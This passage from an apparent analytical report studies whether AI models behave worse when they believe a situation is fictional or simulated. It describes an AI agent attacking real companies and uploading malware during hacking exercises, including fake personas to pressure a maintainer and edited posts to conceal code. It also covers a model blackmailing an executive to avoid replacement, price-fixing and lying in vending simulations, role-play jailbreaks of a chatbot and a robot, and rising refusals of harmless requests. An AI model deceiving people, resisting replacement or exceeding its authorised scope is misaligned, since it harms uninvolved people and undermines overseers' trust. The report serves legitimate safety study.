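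His parents argue that ChatGPT had taught him this pretext and understood that he was probably asking for himself. If they are right, it recognized the danger but gave it too little weight. If it believed the pretext, it seriously misjudged the risk to him, because he had already told it about his suicidal thoughts. The exchange alone doesn't show which happened. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous information when he had offered no fictional pretext, so fiction could explain only part of the failure.

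OpenAI disputes the family's account. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it wrote that the original complaint quoted selective parts of the chats that needed more context. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that the company said in its answer that ChatGPT had directed Raine more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted. According to Storyboard18, OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

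Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge has since coordinated the case with 12 others. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described families still waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible.

The robot case involved a physical action instead of an answer. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* explains that many robots now run on the same kind of model as chatbots. A prompt that changes what a model writes might therefore also change how a robot moves. VnExpress' *AI-powered humanoid robot shoots human after being persuaded* describes a video in which a presenter gave a humanoid robot called Max a BB gun and asked it to shoot him. Max refused several times. The presenter then threatened to shut down AI systems, including Max, and asked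 the robot to play a character who wanted to shoot him. Max raised the gun and fired.

The pellet was as real in the role-play as it would have been after a direct request. Max had already refused to harm the presenter, so it probably recognised the danger, although it may have taken the second request as permission to pretend. The role-play may not have been why Max complied, because the presenter made the threat at the same time. He had also asked repeatedly, and a model that refuses a request several times may still accept it on another try. PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots* treats the video as a stunt by the channel InsideAI, and the video is much weaker evidence than an experiment that repeated the request with and without the role.

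### Villains that models play badly

Models also fail at fiction in the opposite way, by making their villains unconvincing. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, gave leading models scenes from books and asked them to play 800 characters, with 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge model looked for words or actions that didn't fit the character and gave each lapse a penalty from 1 to 5. The researchers then calculated a score:

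S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

D is the sum of the penalties, Dₘ is the largest single penalty, and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks ten times and receives penalties of 4 and 2 would score 5 − 3 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 3.1.

The models scored an average of 3.21 when playing moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for selfish ones and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed and the selfish characters, so the models already had trouble with characters who were selfish but not villains. In one scene, two scheming rulers test each other's weaknesses. GLM-4.6, the best at playing villains, wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with threats and shoving, which is arguably more violent but much less like the characters.

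Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation even when a story needs them. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the same model with and without safety training, and some of their results don't fit. Among villains, the average penalty was higher for loyal characters (3.74) than for cruel ones (3.33), though only 23 of the villains were loyal. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 also scored lower on villains than any Claude model, though the researchers single out Claude for its strong safety training. Another possible explanation is that scheming characters may be harder to write.

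The results also limit the character explanation for jailbreaks, because models seem to carry some of their usual habits into a role. If a model fully became its character, it should find villains no harder to play than heroes. Its usual habits may stop it from giving away a working recipe when it plays a villain, but they can also make the villain a poor liar.

Stronger guardrails can make a model less useful for harmless role-play. When Chowdhury and colleagues shifted the models' activations to undo the effect of a scenario, the models refused more harmful requests, but also more of the harmless requests paired with them. Refusals of the harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and by 87.4 points in Gemma, where refusals of the harmful ones rose by about as much.

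## What have agents done when they took real systems for part of an exercise?

Between January and July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations or tried to deceive real people during security exercises. Many of them wrote that the real systems they had reached were part of the exercise. Anthropic first explained its own models' conduct as a mistake about what was at stake, but about six weeks later it decided that this explanation had been too generous. One of its models had known that its target was a real company, and another kept attacking in tests even when new evidence led it to write that its target might be real.

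### Exercises with an open door

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Before releasing a model, AI companies use these exercises to measure how well it can hack. The exercises have a counterfactual rule that the player may break into the target, which would be a crime almost anywhere else.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. OpenAI had announced a similar incident nine days earlier, and Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 runs of its own security tests. It found three incidents in six runs. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had misunderstood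 each other about the set-up, and Claude could reach the internet. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

In September, Anthropic published an alignment assessment that examined why the models behaved as they did. It added a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. A search of about 481 million further transcripts found nothing else as serious. In each of the seven runs, one agent worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours, without the filters against hacking that Anthropic's public products have.

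| Model | Runs | What it wrote about its targets | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Real, but part of the exercise | The target stopped responding (in the run Anthropic studied most) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Unreleased research model | 1 | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | The model stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Part of the exercise | The model used up its budget |

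For the assessment, Anthropic's researchers read the models' chains of thought, then paused copies of the transcripts at various points and asked the models questions. They also edited what a model had seen and re-ran it from there. The re-runs are the best evidence about causes because they show whether changing what the model saw changed what it did. But each re-run began partway through a long transcript, so the model may partly have been continuing what it had already started.

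### A real company with the right name

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a person who used a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target without success. It then searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name. The model wrote that the website was real and that the 433 people in its records were "real app users", then downloaded their data and deleted an account. According to the July disclosure, the model recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but this never made it stop.

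The model was mistaken about its permission, not about whether its actions affected something real. When researchers asked whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time, and when they asked whether it was authorised to enter the system, it answered yes 75% of the time. But when they then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no such permission.

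The re-runs support this reading. When nothing was changed, Opus 4.7 went on to use or attack the company's site in about 69% of re-runs. Adding a record that showed an established business made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved reading rather than tampering. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. An agent that didn't care about permission would not have responded like this. But the model questioned on its own who owned the site or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of re-runs.

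When asked what the system was, Opus 4.7 gave an average probability of 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. This answer is harder to excuse than its others, because a one in four chance of attacking an uninvolved company is a strong reason to stop and check. The question itself may have raised the doubt, so the figure is only a rough guide to what the model assumed while it was working.

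### How Mythos 5 explained away the evidence

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get Python software. It had reached the real internet by the 30th of its 1,881 actions. At action 81, it met PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next piece of reasoning, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then became fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

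The agent had poor reasons for thinking the environment was staged. It didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine. It also took the date, in 2026, as proof. A model's training text ends before its release, so it can easily mistake the real present for an invented future.

Mythos 5 never seriously reconsidered this conclusion. It needed a phone number to register an email address, and it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number, which would be a strange thing for an exercise to require. PyPI removed the package less than an hour after the upload, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that inspect new software. One of the systems leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. It treated the systems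 as scripted characters in the exercise.

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the repository was part of the simulation, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated that explanation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements.

One reason for the change was a comparison between Mythos 5 and separate copies of it. Researchers showed the copies each result Mythos 5 had received, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

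This comparison probably overstates the bias. The copies hadn't seen the prompt stating that there was no internet access, and a good exercise is supposed to look real. Bayes' rule shows how much weight the prompt deserved:

odds after the evidence = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

The odds here are the odds that the internet is real, and each L is how many times more likely a piece of evidence would be on the real internet than in a simulation. If the prompt justifies starting odds of 1 to 99, one sign that is twice as likely on the real internet raises them only to 2 to 99, so Mythos 5 could reasonably have dismissed it. Ten independent signs of that strength would raise the odds to 1,024 to 99, or about 91%. A model that attributes every sign to a skilled designer is in effect setting every L to 1, so no amount of evidence can change its conclusion.

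How the model's answers changed over time is better evidence of bias. When researchers asked at different points whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged that they might most often soon after it had settled on its plan, about 88% of the time. By action 250 it did so only about 15% of the time, and by the time it published the package, almost never. Evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating throughout, so an unbiased reader should have become more likely to acknowledge the possibility.

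Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when researchers described its reply as a private note (27% of the time) than when they didn't (13%). When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

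The re-runs are the most direct test of how much the supposed simulation mattered. Researchers added evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of re-runs, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as it had before. Only an unmistakable statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of re-runs.

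Mythos 5 therefore seems unwilling to attack a system it knows is real, but willing to attack one it only suspects is real. This behaviour falls between misjudging the stakes and discounting the harm. Anthropic describes it as recklessness combined with reasoning biased towards finishing the task.

A tendency to continue what it was already doing may explain some of the model's behavior. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came after the reminder.

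Anthropic also used a tool that describes a model's activations in words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tool's description indicated that something was real. Such descriptions can be wrong, and Anthropic treats them as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

### The model that stopped

The research model lost its target partway through the exercise because the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While searching for it, the model reached the public internet. Unlike Mythos 5, it used about 50,000 tokens to test whether this internet was real. The security certificates were genuine, but a few replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet.

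On that assumption, the agent mistook neighbouring systems for other players' targets and broke into one that belonged to an uninvolved company. About 200 actions later, it recognised a real company's name, declared the system out of scope and ended the attack.

In July, Anthropic gave this as a reason for cautious optimism, because the model that stopped was the newest of the three. The September re-runs make the decision look more like luck. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs that started from the moment it had recognised the company. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if a model that has argued its way past the evidence once tends to do so again, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

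Whether the model took the company to be real affected its actions. It never stopped when researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. It was also franker about itself than Mythos 5, and it at least partly conceded that its reasoning had been biased every time researchers asked.

In the test most favourable to the model, researchers added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then quit in every re-run within four turns of losing its target. The original exercise had not included this option.

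The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information. In 87% of its reasoning, it treated the machines as part of the exercise. It raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in about 1%, and never described the environment as simulated. It seems to have made the same mistake about permission as Opus 4.7, with even less thought about who might own the machines. Anthropic has studied this case less than the others and considers it the least worrying.

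Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models did the damage. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate all four incidents. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the unusually wide access that METR's researchers received. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. A separate METR review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on a report that Anthropic had written, so it is no substitute for those findings. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can at least check the most serious case.

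### The AI Security Institute's incident

Mythos 5 behaved similarly in tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. This was standard in its hacking tests at the time but no longer is. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test machines.

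AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%).

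In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the agent telling a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

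AISI accepts part of the blame. In several runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the exercise only by going beyond its intended scope. AISI also hadn't told the agent to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought a model with safety training would need that instruction. But the faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation, since the agent behaved similarly in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

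AISI wrote that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional scenario. The deception doesn't settle this, because hiding evidence from a maintainer could mean that the agent knew it was doing wrong, but an agent that thought the maintainer was a character in a game would also try to fool him. We therefore can't classify this incident as confidently as Anthropic's. A false statement that the agent was offline is unlikely to explain what Mythos 5 did at AISI, so that excuse probably doesn't cover every incident.

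By October, AISI and Anthropic had both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they had tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that they are being tested.

### An attack without the excuse, and a mistake without the game

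In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, mostly to find out how a hacking test was scored. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that the agents discounted the harm, joining the attack even though they knew it was out of scope and unethical. Opus 4.7 had at least supposed that its target was part of the exercise, but Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded this about Hugging Face.

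In April 2026, during ordinary work, a coding agent deleted data belonging to the software company PocketOS. It had wrongly assumed that the deletion would affect only a test environment, a separate copy of a system where programmers can try things safely. The agent wasn't in a capture-the-flag exercise or attacking a fictional company, so agents can treat something real as disposable even outside a game.

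### How far the false premise is an excuse

In July, Anthropic almost entirely excused the models because of the false premise. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay more in how people had run the tests than in the models. It wrote that the models had concluded "arguably reasonably" that the systems they reached were simulations. It also contrasted Claude, which had used a connection that was already open, with OpenAI's agents, which had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of their test environment.

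Willison (2026), an independent commentator on AI, drew less of a distinction between the two companies' cases. He called Anthropic's incidents less impressive than OpenAI's but wrote that this was "turning into something of a pattern". The most detailed criticism came from Anthropic itself in September, when it described the conduct as misaligned and the incidents as serious. It still said that the models had pursued only the task they were given and had not tried to hide their actions.

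The premise excuses some of the conduct, because the models were following instructions to attack and the people in charge had told them something false about where they were. An agent in a hacking exercise can't abandon the task whenever a target looks realistic, because the exercise would then measure nothing.

A false premise justifies less as the evidence against it grows. Someone told that a fire alarm is only a drill has a good reason to stay at their desk, but a much weaker one after smelling smoke. The agent also doesn't need to be sure that the premise is false before it stops. Suppose that attacking a real company is 100 times as bad as failing an exercise. At Mythos 5's first estimate of a 5% chance that its target was real, the expected harm of continuing is five times the harm of giving up. At its revised estimate of 1 to 2%, it is one to two times. The ratio of 100 is invented,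 and probably too low for releasing malicious software to the public.

The premise doesn't excuse errors outside its scope. Opus 4.7 didn't think it was attacking a simulation, where the attack would have been harmless. It took a matching name and an open connection as evidence that it had permission, and nothing in its prompt supported that inference.

These incidents are only limited evidence that a game's false rules make an agent take real harm less seriously. The research model's re-runs show that calling the setting simulated can keep an attack going. They don't show that the game changed how much the model cared about harm to real people, since the same model always stopped when its reasoning began by stating that the company was real. The agents that attacked Hugging Face discounted real harm most clearly, and they didn't need to believe anything false about the target to do so. Several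 of the incidents also involved an impossible task and a strong drive to finish it, which could explain much of the conduct that Anthropic first attributed to the supposed simulation.

Training may have made agents more likely to mistake real systems for part of an exercise. Models practise many tasks on mock websites, where they are right to conclude that nothing is real. In about one in 4,000 of its training episodes, Mythos 5 used this conclusion to justify a reckless or dishonest act. In one case, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that the site was a sandbox anyway. This behaviour became less common as training went on, so the training doesn't seem to have steadily rewarded it.

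Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 on tasks that were impossible by design, where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. Employees found the version trained without those tasks more usable, and Anthropic released that one. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left the tasks out.

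## Does thinking a situation is unreal make a model behave worse?

The effect seems to depend on what the model thinks the unreal situation is for. Claude models have generally behaved better when they suspected someone was testing their conduct. Models that thought a situation was a game, a simulation or a test of skill have sometimes behaved worse. However, much of this evidence comes from simulations that never varied whether the situation seemed real.

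Thinking a situation is unreal could make a model behave worse or better. A model that thinks nothing is at stake has less reason to be careful, which helps to explain why some of the agents in section 6 attacked real companies. But an artificial situation usually has an author, and the model may suspect that the author is watching. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that someone is testing it. This belief might make the model behave better than usual, as people drive more carefully during a driving test.

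### Blackmail at a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested 16 models by putting them in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The researchers had blocked the honest ways to prevent the replacement, for example by making the chief executive unreachable. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs. None of the 16 models blackmailed anyone when they faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals.

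The researchers then ran the scenario 500 more times, adding a notice that Opus 4 was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should work out which before going on.

| What Opus 4 concluded | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| It was in an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| It was in a real deployment | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | Not reported |

The gap is large, but Opus 4's conclusion about whether the situation was real may not have caused it, because the model reached that conclusion itself rather than being assigned it. Reading the emails sceptically in a given run, for example, might have made the model more likely both to notice that the plot was contrived and to reject blackmail. Anthropic also warns that the model's stated conclusion may not reflect what it believed, if it believed anything definite.

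Comparing runs with and without the notice is more informative, because the researchers decided when to include it. Even if Opus 4 had blackmailed the executive in every run where it reached no conclusion, its overall rate with the notice would have been only 30%. Without the notice, the rate was 86% or 96%, depending on whether the model also had a goal that conflicted with the company's. Every version already asked the model to think about its next steps, so extra deliberation probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Most likely, the notice made Opus 4 consider that it might be in a test, which made it behave better.

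### Changing the suspicion from inside

Researchers can also change a model's suspicion by steering its activations, the method described in section 4. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes one such experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, including one for fake or suspicious content. When researchers suppressed that feature, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more.

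*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's results for a newer Claude model. Suppressing a direction that separates testing from conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Suppressing other directions for evaluation awareness, or random ones, had much smaller effects. Even with its suspicion of being tested suppressed, the newer model misbehaved less often than an unaltered Sonnet 4.5, so the effect of suspicion was smaller than the difference between the two models.

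These experiments fit the blackmail result, but a direction for evaluation awareness may overlap with the directions that control refusal, as *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) explains. Suppressing the awareness direction could then weaken the model's restraint directly, and the model would misbehave more even if its beliefs about the test played no part. The comparison with random directions doesn't rule this out, because a random direction would rarely overlap much with refusal.

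Another difficulty is that researchers often measure suspicion by counting how often a model mentions a test, but a model can stop mentioning a test and still behave as though it is in one. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints, a kind of label in Python code, more often in situations that looked like tests. They then resampled one model's reasoning to remove every detectable mention of a test. The model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in apparent tests, and in a smaller model the gap was 65.3 points.

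Telling a model that it is not in a test may not work either. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told several models that they were deployed, then asked whether they were being evaluated. The models still answered yes 15% to 55% of the time. Requests written like an AI researcher's, with technical vocabulary and citations, made every model more suspicious.

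Baek and colleagues use this to argue that suspicion may have another effect. A model may misbehave in a test to please researchers who seem to want an interesting result. The evidence is limited, since their measurements of internal activity couldn't distinguish eagerness to please from deliberate scheming. The idea also fits poorly with Opus 4, which misbehaved far less when it said it was in an evaluation. Still, a model may respond to what it thinks the tester wants, which isn't always good behaviour.

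### Dishonest vending machines

The best-known evidence that models behave worse when they think a situation is unreal comes from Vending-Bench, a test by the AI testing company Andon Labs. A model runs a simulated vending machine business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the model manages stock and prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them dishonest. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines.

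Claude Opus 4.6 made far more money than its rivals in February 2026, partly through misconduct. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, the model avoided paying refunds and coordinated prices with competitors. Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that this cartel raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also reports that Andon Labs thought the model had probably worked out that it was in a simulation, and gave this as a likely reason for its behaviour.

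Later models behaved similarly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 remarked that its customers were simulated, lied to a supplier about a competing offer, and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock. In the company's other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers and ignoring complaints that warranted refunds. It also broke 11 agreements with competitors. GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

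Every Vending-Bench business is simulated, so we can't tell from these runs whether the same models would have been more honest with real customers. When a model remarks that the customers aren't real, that belief could be why it was dishonest, or the remark could be an excuse for something it was going to do anyway. Opus 4.6 also had instructions to do whatever it took to make money, which might lead a model to form a price cartel even if it never doubted its customers were real.

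Comparisons between models suggest that being in a simulation doesn't fully explain bad behaviour. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed cartels, lied about refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these behaviours, Opus 4.8 engaged only in price fixing, and did so less often. All four models were in a simulation, so something else must have differed, although Opus 4.8 may have been less inclined to treat the business as a game.

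In a version of the simulation where insurance fraud was possible, Fable 5 never committed any. Andon Labs takes this as evidence that awareness of the simulation doesn't account for all of the model's misconduct, because if Fable 5 thought nothing in the simulation mattered, it should have been as willing to defraud an insurer as to fix prices. That is reasonable, but Fable 5 may have had an idea of which kinds of ruthlessness were part of the game, much as people playing Monopoly will bankrupt their friends but not steal from the bank.

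Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that one of Andon Labs' founders considers it unclear whether models separate a simulation from reality as human players do. Comparing the same model in a simulated shop and a real one would be the obvious test. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven of the company's real vending machines, with more than 500 customers and over $14,000 in sales. But those machines used older models, so they can't serve as a comparison for the 2026 simulations.

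### War games and simpler games

War games raise the same problem with larger imaginary stakes. A model that orders a nuclear strike in a simulated war might be reckless, or it might be trying to win, as a human player would. The number of strikes doesn't show which explanation is right, so researchers would need to rerun the crisis with a description that made it seem less like a game.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) varied the description in this way in simpler games. It tested models on realistic dilemmas in which the outcome depended on what another party did. Adding numerical payoffs made a scenario look more like an exercise in game theory, and led the models to act more selfishly. The researchers also tested 490 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. When the story was removed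 and only the payoffs were left, the models chose betrayal about 91% of the time on average.

This is better evidence than Vending-Bench that a game-like presentation changes how models behave. But it doesn't isolate the effect of believing the situation is unreal, because numerical payoffs also make the profitable choice easier to see, and removing the story removes the people who could get hurt.

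A game can also bring out better behaviour if its instructions use moral language. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes tests of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that changed only the wording of the instructions, not the payoffs. Pairs of models earned more on average with a moral description than with standard game-theory language, which suggests they cooperated more. A war game that describes its players as rivals competing for points might therefore produce more aggression than one that describes them as leaders responsible for millions of people, even if the models recognise both as games.

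### A test of conduct and a game

Much of the apparent conflict in this evidence comes from treating all suspicions that a situation is artificial as the same belief. *Why Did My Model Do That?* distinguishes evaluation awareness, where a model infers that someone is testing a particular property and adjusts its behaviour, from simulation awareness, where it notices only that the environment feels artificial.

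A model that thinks it is being tested has a reason to behave well, because the test seems to measure good conduct. But if it thinks it is playing a game, it may have a reason to do things that would be wrong elsewhere. Poker players, for instance, are supposed to bluff. If the model thinks the situation is a puzzle, it may even treat a prohibition as part of the challenge and look for a way around it.

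The word "test" can cover both beliefs. When Gemini 3 Pro gave the dangerous diving advice in section 3, it had recognised that it was being tested, but apparently on whether it could follow a pattern. If it had suspected a safety test, it might have warned the swimmer.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, measured this difference directly. They took 55 harmful requests that had often made the open model Qwen3 32B suspect it was being tested, and gave it each one 500 times. Another model then sorted the answers by what Qwen had written about being tested in its reasoning.

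| What Qwen thought the user was testing | Share of answers | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no mention of a test) | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| Its abilities, such as following instructions | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| Its limits, such as whether it would refuse | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| Something it didn't specify | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Qwen refused nearly twice as often when it thought the user was testing its limits as when it thought the user was testing its abilities. But it refused slightly more often when it suspected a test of its abilities than when it mentioned no test, so the table doesn't show that suspecting a test of ability makes a model behave worse than suspecting nothing. Some requests may also have been more likely to raise one suspicion than another, which would affect these totals.

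To check whether the belief itself affected Qwen's behaviour, Zhuang and Aranguri took answers in which Qwen hadn't mentioned a test and replaced one sentence of its reasoning. Of the 11 replacement sentences they tried, 10 moved Qwen's behaviour in the expected direction compared with a general remark that the user was testing it. Qwen complied 21.9 percentage points more often after a sentence about testing its ability to follow complex instructions than after one about testing its ability to refuse. Results for a second open model, OLMo 3 32B, were broadly similar.

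This is good evidence that the two kinds of suspicion have different effects. But a sentence about refusing puts the idea of refusal into the model's reasoning, which could make it refuse without changing what it believes. A sentence stating that the situation was a game, with no mention of abilities or refusals, would be a more direct test of the belief at issue in Vending-Bench.

When Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen towards evaluation awareness in the same experiment, the share of its suspicions that were only about tests of its limits fell from 43.9% to 19.4%, while the share that were only about tests of its abilities rose from 28.9% to 57.0%. This complicates the steering results, because turning evaluation awareness up or down may also change which kind of test the model suspects, and the two kinds affect its behaviour differently.

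The evidence for better behaviour and for worse behaviour can therefore both be right. The blackmail scenario presents a moral dilemma, so a model that finds it artificial is likely to suspect a test of its morals. Vending-Bench keeps score in dollars, which makes it look like a contest. The hacking exercises in section 6 measured skill, so an agent that suspected a test had little reason to think its conduct was being tested.

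### Telling tests from real work

If models could always recognise a test, their behaviour in tests would be a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they often can't. The researchers collected records of staff at the UK's AI Security Institute using Claude for coding, had another model simulate sessions with the same kinds of task, and asked Claude models to pick out the simulations.

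Even the best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right only 62% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The models much more easily recognised scenarios that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research as tests, often because the work was so sensitive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 26.5% of these scenarios without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. For the pre-release Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

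Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but this is only partly reassuring, because a model that suspected its conduct was being tested would have had a reason to behave well. They argue that suspicion makes a test less reliable when it comes from a clumsy simulation than when it comes from the task itself. If a real request to alter a safety system would make the model just as suspicious, its behaviour in the test is still a reasonable guide to its behaviour in real use. The test is much less informative if the model is suspicious only because the simulated files look fake.

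*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable.

### Reading misbehaviour in a simulation

Harm in a simulation can be hard to interpret. In May 2026 the company Emergence AI reported on AI agents that had run in a virtual world for 15 days. OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* says that the agents, which used models such as Gemini and Grok, committed arson, theft and violence, and that some deleted themselves. The entry's AI-generated assessment counts this as realised harm to property and communities, although the burned property was all virtual.

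An agent that burns a virtual building might have burned a real one if it could, or it might have treated fire as something the world allowed players to do, like someone burning an imaginary castle in a text adventure. To tell which, researchers would need to know what the agent thought the world was and whether it behaved differently when the world seemed real. The other agents matter too, since the Claude agent in section 3 behaved differently among different neighbours, although its simulated town was equally unreal in both cases.

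Simulations can exaggerate or understate a model's misconduct, depending on what the model believes. Suppose a model suspects a test of its conduct in a share t of runs, thinks it is playing a game in a share g, and takes the situation as real in a share r. If it misbehaves at rates mₜ, m₉ and mᵣ under these beliefs, its measured rate is

measured rate = t × mₜ + g × m₉ + r × mᵣ

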